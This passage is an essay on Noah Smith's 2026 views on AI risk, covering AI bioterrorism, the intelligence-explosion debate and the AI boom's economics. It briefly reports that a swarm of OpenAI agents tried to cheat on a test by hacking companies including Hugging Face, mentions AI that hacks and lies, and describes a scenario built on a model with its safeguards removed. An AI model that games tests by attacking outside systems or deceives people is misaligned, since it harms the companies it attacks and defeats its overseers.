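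He also looked at a 2023 survey of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and 10%. He concluded that "we at least better act as if the ten percenters are right." That is a sensible rule for deciding how careful to be, but not a reason to think 10% is correct. A reader who gave both clusters equal weight would arrive at about 5%.

Smith said he would lower his estimate if someone showed him that deadly viruses will always be very hard to engineer, or that AI agents are very hard to jailbreak. Even the models' original figure of 1.5% would be an alarming chance of losing civilization, so the case for taking the danger seriously does not depend much on the exact number.

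### How to frighten policymakers

Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for expecting AI to become more like an agent. Smith said he thought less of Yudkowsky than before. He accused Yudkowsky and his followers of talking about superintelligence so relentlessly that they had made it much harder to address other dangers from AI. He said Yudkowsky's work had "massively raised P(Doom)".

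Smith told Shapira that even if Yudkowsky were entirely right about superintelligence, governments do not take drastic action against things that have never happened, so explaining the danger more clearly only makes them less likely to act. People he met in Washington would first ask, "You're not with the Yudkowsky people, are you?" He advised Shapira to decide which policies would reduce the risk and then work out what would persuade officials to adopt them. He would begin with bioterrorism using the agents that already exist, because it is closer to things officials have seen, and he said that if this did not frighten someone, a machine god would not either.

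Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a milder version of this complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI got the most attention, and that their quasi-religious language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable.

Shapira agreed that if superintelligence were not a real threat, it would be a shame that Yudkowsky's followers were distracting people from bioterrorism. He admitted that he rarely spoke to anyone in Washington and that Smith might be right about how to persuade officials. But he thought good policy was unlikely while most people's P(doom) was far too low, and he saw changing their minds as his job. He also said some people in Washington supported the message of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, and others agreed with it but were not yet comfortable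 saying so publicly. In April 2026 Shapira welcomed Senator Bernie Sanders "aboard the Doom Train". Sanders is only one senator, but Smith's theory would not have predicted his support.

Smith's claim about governments is too sweeping. In 1967, they agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there. More plausibly, officials find it easier to act on a danger that resembles one they know, and this weaker claim is enough to support Smith's advice.

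The advice has a different problem. Fear of bioterrorism might lead governments to check who is ordering DNA, tighten laboratory security, or require AI companies to make their models harder to jailbreak, but these measures would do little to stop a company from building a superintelligence. Someone who shares Shapira's fears would eventually have to explain why governments should go further, and officials who had acted only to prevent a plague might think they had already solved the problem.

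Shapira put the risk of a disaster with no survivors at about 50%, but Smith said the gap between 50% and 10% did not yet make a real difference to the direction policy should take. Smith was unsure whether pausing AI development would be right. He and Shapira agreed that people should be more scared than they were, whereas a couple of years earlier Smith would have said people were about as scared as they should be.

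Smith followed his own advice on what to talk about when he discussed AI and bioterrorism at a technology summit in Washington. The conversation appeared on March 24, 2026, a week after the debate, as an episode of Turpentine's *"Econ 102" with Noah Smith and Erik Torenberg*. In it, he also explained why he was still not worried about AI causing job losses.

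## Biosecurity, the intelligence explosion and the AI boom, August to December 2026

On August 28, 2026, Smith published *Here's how we're all going to die*, an essay devoted to AI bioterrorism. He called this threat the first apocalyptic scenario he had ever found plausible. He did not think even a nuclear war would bring down civilization. Compared with AI bioterrorism, he wrote, cyberattacks were "a pinprick" and misinformation was "a joke".

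### The August scenario

The essay moves the March story of the rejected teenager to 2029 and gives him a Chinese language model with its safeguards removed. Scientists soon identify the diseases he releases, and AI helps them design vaccines overnight, but by then most people are infected. About a tenth of humanity survives, and civilization collapses.

The boy's model is some way behind the best of its day, so the safeguards that American companies put on their newest products would not stop him. His opponents have better AI but still lose because they start two months late. Smith uses this to answer the objection he hears most often, that AI will simply make a vaccine. Governments needed months to distribute Covid vaccines that scientists already knew how to make, and designing a vaccine faster does not speed up its distribution.

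Smith estimated, "off the top of my head", that AI bioterrorism had a 10% chance of bringing down civilization and a 30% chance of causing "truly world-changing" destruction. He gave no time frame, though a 10% chance by 2030 would justify emergency measures that a 10% chance by 2100 might not.

The last step of Smith's story is also weaker than he makes it sound. The surviving tenth of humanity would be about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in the mid-1700s. They might well lose the power grid and much else, but Smith does not explain why they would be back in the Neolithic within months.

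### Claus Wilke's reply

Claus Wilke, a biologist who develops AI systems for designing proteins, thought the idea was close to magical thinking. The blog post *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes his reply at length. He pointed out that he, unlike Smith, had designed viruses on a computer. He accepted that somebody might one day do harm with an AI-designed germ, but expected deaths in the hundreds or low thousands, about as many as a fertilizer bomb in a crowded mall could cause. He was "quite confident" that nobody needed to worry about millions of deaths for at least a few decades.

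Wilke's main reason was a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Seasonal flu spreads easily between people but is usually mild, whereas H5N1 bird flu is much more severe and has never spread well among humans. He wrote that nobody has done the basic science needed to combine the two traits. He also wrote that an AI could not skip the long and expensive experiments, and compared the belief that it could to a religion.

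Wilke also thought that Covid was close to the worst a pandemic virus can do. It killed many millions, yet most cases were mild enough for people to ignore and keep spreading the virus. He wrote that the protection against any virus is disease surveillance, vaccination, cleaner indoor air and hand washing, but that all of this is boring and "doesn't sell Substack subscriptions".

Smith's motives are not evidence for or against his claims about viruses. He published the August essay for paying subscribers, so he has something to gain from frightening them, but he had spent the previous three years telling the same readers that AI would probably not kill them.

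The claim about Covid is the weakest part of Wilke's case. Smallpox spread easily and was far deadlier. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. The Aztecs had no immunity or vaccines, so a modern population might fare much better, but a virus can clearly be worse than Covid.

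### Tests and laboratory trials

The evidence better supports Wilke's point about the missing science. Researchers have used AI to create working viruses, but these infect bacteria, and according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* they are more than 90% similar to existing viruses. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* makes the same distinction: AI can help design a complete viral genome, but nobody has shown that it can design a virus that would cause a pandemic.

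The evidence conflicts on how much AI helps someone with no training. In spring 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong and is meant to require knowledge that people pick up through lab work. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists. An Anthropic trial the same spring found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

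A laboratory trial produced much less alarming results. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices five tasks and let some of them use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Only 5 to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and AI made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial shows that people can get excellent advice from AI and still be unable to carry it out. But if the groups were of similar size, only about four or five people in each succeeded, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The models are also more than a year old now.

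The teenager in Smith's scenario avoids this problem by having a laboratory do the work. His chances therefore depend less on his own skill than on whether suppliers check their customers. In early 2026, American law did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Donald Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's order on screening, and the deadline for a replacement had passed. Two senators had just introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

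Biological attacks remain extremely rare, even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about AI helping a trained scientist than about it helping a novice. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) recounts five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Someone who hides their country could just as well work for a government laboratory as be a lone killer.

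### Smith's answer in December

Smith does not seem to have answered Wilke by name. On December 4 he published *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), a video discussion with the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. In the introduction, he argued against "a number of biologists" as a group.

Smith argued that experts keep underestimating how soon AI will overtake them. In October the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI would need until about 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI proved it within weeks. Smith also cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. The median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) in 2034, but AI had already done it by April 2025.

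This is a good reason to distrust Wilke's "few decades", but much weaker evidence that a civilization-ending virus is possible. An AI can check a proof on a computer, but somebody has to test a virus in the physical world. Smith admitted that biology is not mathematics, and added that everyone would already be dead if it were.

Smith came closer to addressing the trade-off when he wrote that natural germs kill people "by accident" while trying to reproduce. Evolution has never selected viruses for killing as many people as possible, so the absence of such a virus in nature does not prove that nobody could make one. But Wilke's point was that nobody knows how to make one, and Smith's answer relies on future AI to find out.

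He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilization. Esvelt wrote that most designs would fail, but that enough attempts would still be a serious problem. He added that any cautious person who knew of a way to do it would keep quiet. This makes the dispute hard to settle, because people would also say nothing if no such way existed.

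Jason Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University, took a position between Smith's and Wilke's. The notes to his October interview, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), describe the danger as real but not a threat to civilization. That view fits the public evidence better than either Smith's 10% estimate or Wilke's assurance that millions of deaths are decades away.

The disagreement matters less for policy than its tone suggests. Smith and Wilke both want better vaccines, earlier detection of outbreaks and cleaner indoor air. But Smith thinks human bodies "will never be fortresses", so he also wants to stop anyone from making such weapons in the first place. The rules for that are thin. Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University say that the governance needed to steer AI virus design safely does not yet exist, as Ball reports in *AI is designing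 viruses. What could possibly go wrong?*

### September's alarm about superintelligence

Less than two weeks after Smith's essay, the public did become frightened of AI, but mostly of superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His post had 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

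Smith described the aftermath in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 14, 2026). Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. The missing pieces were skeptics and China, and Smith wanted to make both "properly scared". His worry about China follows from the August scenario, because no American law would remove a Chinese model from a teenager's computer.

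These events tested Smith's claim in March that governments take no drastic action against dangers they have never seen. Sanders's bill counts against the claim, because it was aimed at superintelligence itself and followed a warning similar to Yudkowsky's. Smith had advised campaigners to begin with bioterrorism, but bioterrorism did not put AI on the national news.

The timing is more favorable to him. As Smith pointed out, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, but neither departure drew anything like this reaction. The message had hardly changed, but by September 2026 there had been real incidents. In the best known, a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown, and *Regulate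 or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) linked it to that month's calls for regulation.

OpenAI had also just solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Smith thought this might help explain the reaction, as might the fact that AI had become much more capable. The reaction therefore cannot be attributed to the attack alone. Still, the episode suggests that an actual incident, even a cyberattack of the kind Smith had just called a pinprick, makes people listen to warnings about much larger dangers, and that the incident need not involve biology.

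His claim about drastic action has survived so far. Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill later in September, but it had not become law when Reason (November 2026) examined it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*

### Does an intelligence explosion matter?

Coxon and Amodei were both worried about AI that improves itself. If each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last one did, abilities could increase rapidly in an intelligence explosion. On September 27, Smith published a guest post by Naam on Noahpinion, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which made the case against this.

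Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified model, suppose that one unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce *r* further units. Progress sustains itself if *r* is 1 or more. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and each unit leads to 1/(1 − *r*) units in total, or about 1.1 to 1.25. AI would then add usefully to progress, but the additional gains would die away.

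Naam thought the loop was weak, partly because AI can automate only short stretches of AI research and partly because new ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the pace therefore takes exponentially more money and compute. He also saw no sign that progress was speeding up, but acknowledged that he might be wrong and that forecasters had often underestimated AI.

Smith's summary of the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on November 20, 2026, shows that even the basic facts are unsettled. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, because each step forward takes more resources than the last, but they find that progress has accelerated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also finds that progress has accelerated. In a report on Anthropic's research, published after Naam's post, METR guessed that AI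 was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration. It relied on Anthropic's private data and the company's own measure of ability, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. Even if METR is right, faster progress is not yet an explosion, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself would also speed up progress.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much more, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields a machine can check its answers and practice thousands of times. In mathematics, he says, AI went from bad at arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years.

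When Smith introduced Naam's post, he called himself "agnostic" about an intelligence explosion and said that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not it "explodes into an actual god in 2027". By November he was "increasingly skeptical" that AI-safety discussions should revolve around such an explosion.

That makes sense if the main danger is a murderer using an obedient AI, since the murderer needs a capable model but not a self-improving one. It makes less sense for Shapira's fears. If AI improves gradually, people can notice when a model misbehaves and correct the next one, but in an intelligence explosion they may not get a second chance. Smith had said in March that small accidents would warn people before a large one, which also requires time between the small accidents and the large one.

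The speed of AI progress matters even for bioterrorism, the AI risk that worries Smith most. In December he wrote that people should plan for whatever AI will be able to do by the time society has built a robust biological defense. An intelligence explosion would leave less time to build that defense. If godlike AI arrives in 2027 rather than 2040, society will have about 13 fewer years.

No AI-safety writer seems to have replied directly to the November essay. Four days after it appeared, Patel (2026) answered skeptics in general in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, but still expected superintelligence by 2030. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction of AI from the speed and scale of the change. In those terms, Smith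 has come to agree with the AI-safety community about much of the direction, but thinks the community argues too much about the speed.

### Krugman and Azhar on the AI boom

Meanwhile, Smith was still defending AI as an economist. His most prominent opponent was Paul Krugman, the Nobel laureate and former New York Times columnist. Krugman had argued in July, in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), that extreme inequality would magnify the harm AI does. On September 30 he wrote about AI's unpopularity in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026). A Wall Street Journal poll had found that only 28% of Americans wanted AI to go full speed ahead.

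Krugman thought people were right to be afraid of AI that hacks computers and lies about it, although he also suspected companies of advertising the danger to attract investors. He also had a more ordinary explanation, that AI was "of, by and for oligarchs". He wrote that corporations had never before spent so much to create so few jobs, and that their spending was helping to push up interest rates. Data centers need few staff once they are running. Building them takes less labor than one might expect from the amount spent, because about two-thirds of the money goes to computer hardware and related equipment, most of it imported. Total spending on non-residential construction had stayed roughly flat under Trump despite the boom.

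Smith replied on October 5 in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026). He called Krugman the greatest economics writer in the world, but noted that in 1998 Krugman had predicted the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. He argued that jobs should be counted by looking at employment, not spending. Construction employment had risen since late 2022, in total and as a share of the workforce, and the trades needed for data centers had gained the most. Construction workers' real wages had also risen. He added that Krugman had ignored the boom's benefits for consumers, public finances and the wider economy.

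Smith's starting date makes his case look stronger than it is. According to Krugman, investment in information technology took off only in late 2024, and Biden's support for clean energy contributed heavily to the earlier rise in construction. Smith acknowledged that growth in construction employment paused in 2025, when AI should have been pushing it up, and blamed Trump's deportations. That is plausible, since by his figures 13% of construction workers are undocumented, but it makes total construction employment a poor measure of AI's effect.

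Smith's evidence about particular trades is better, and a later estimate supports it. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs estimated construction employment tied to data centers at 319,000 jobs above trend. So "hardly any jobs" goes too far, though 319,000 jobs is only about 0.2% of American employment. Krugman is more convincing on who gains most, because the number of electricians hired is little evidence of who owns the data centers. Smith conceded that nobody knows how AI will affect the distribution of income and wealth in the long run, and that ordinary Americans could benefit more than they do. Krugman does not seem to have published a reply.

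The construction jobs will last only while construction continues. Smith discussed the risk of a crash in an October 15 post comparing AI with the railroads, and again in *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (Smith and Azhar, 2026), a November 9 podcast with Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View. Smith did not think he and Azhar had reached "any firm conclusions".
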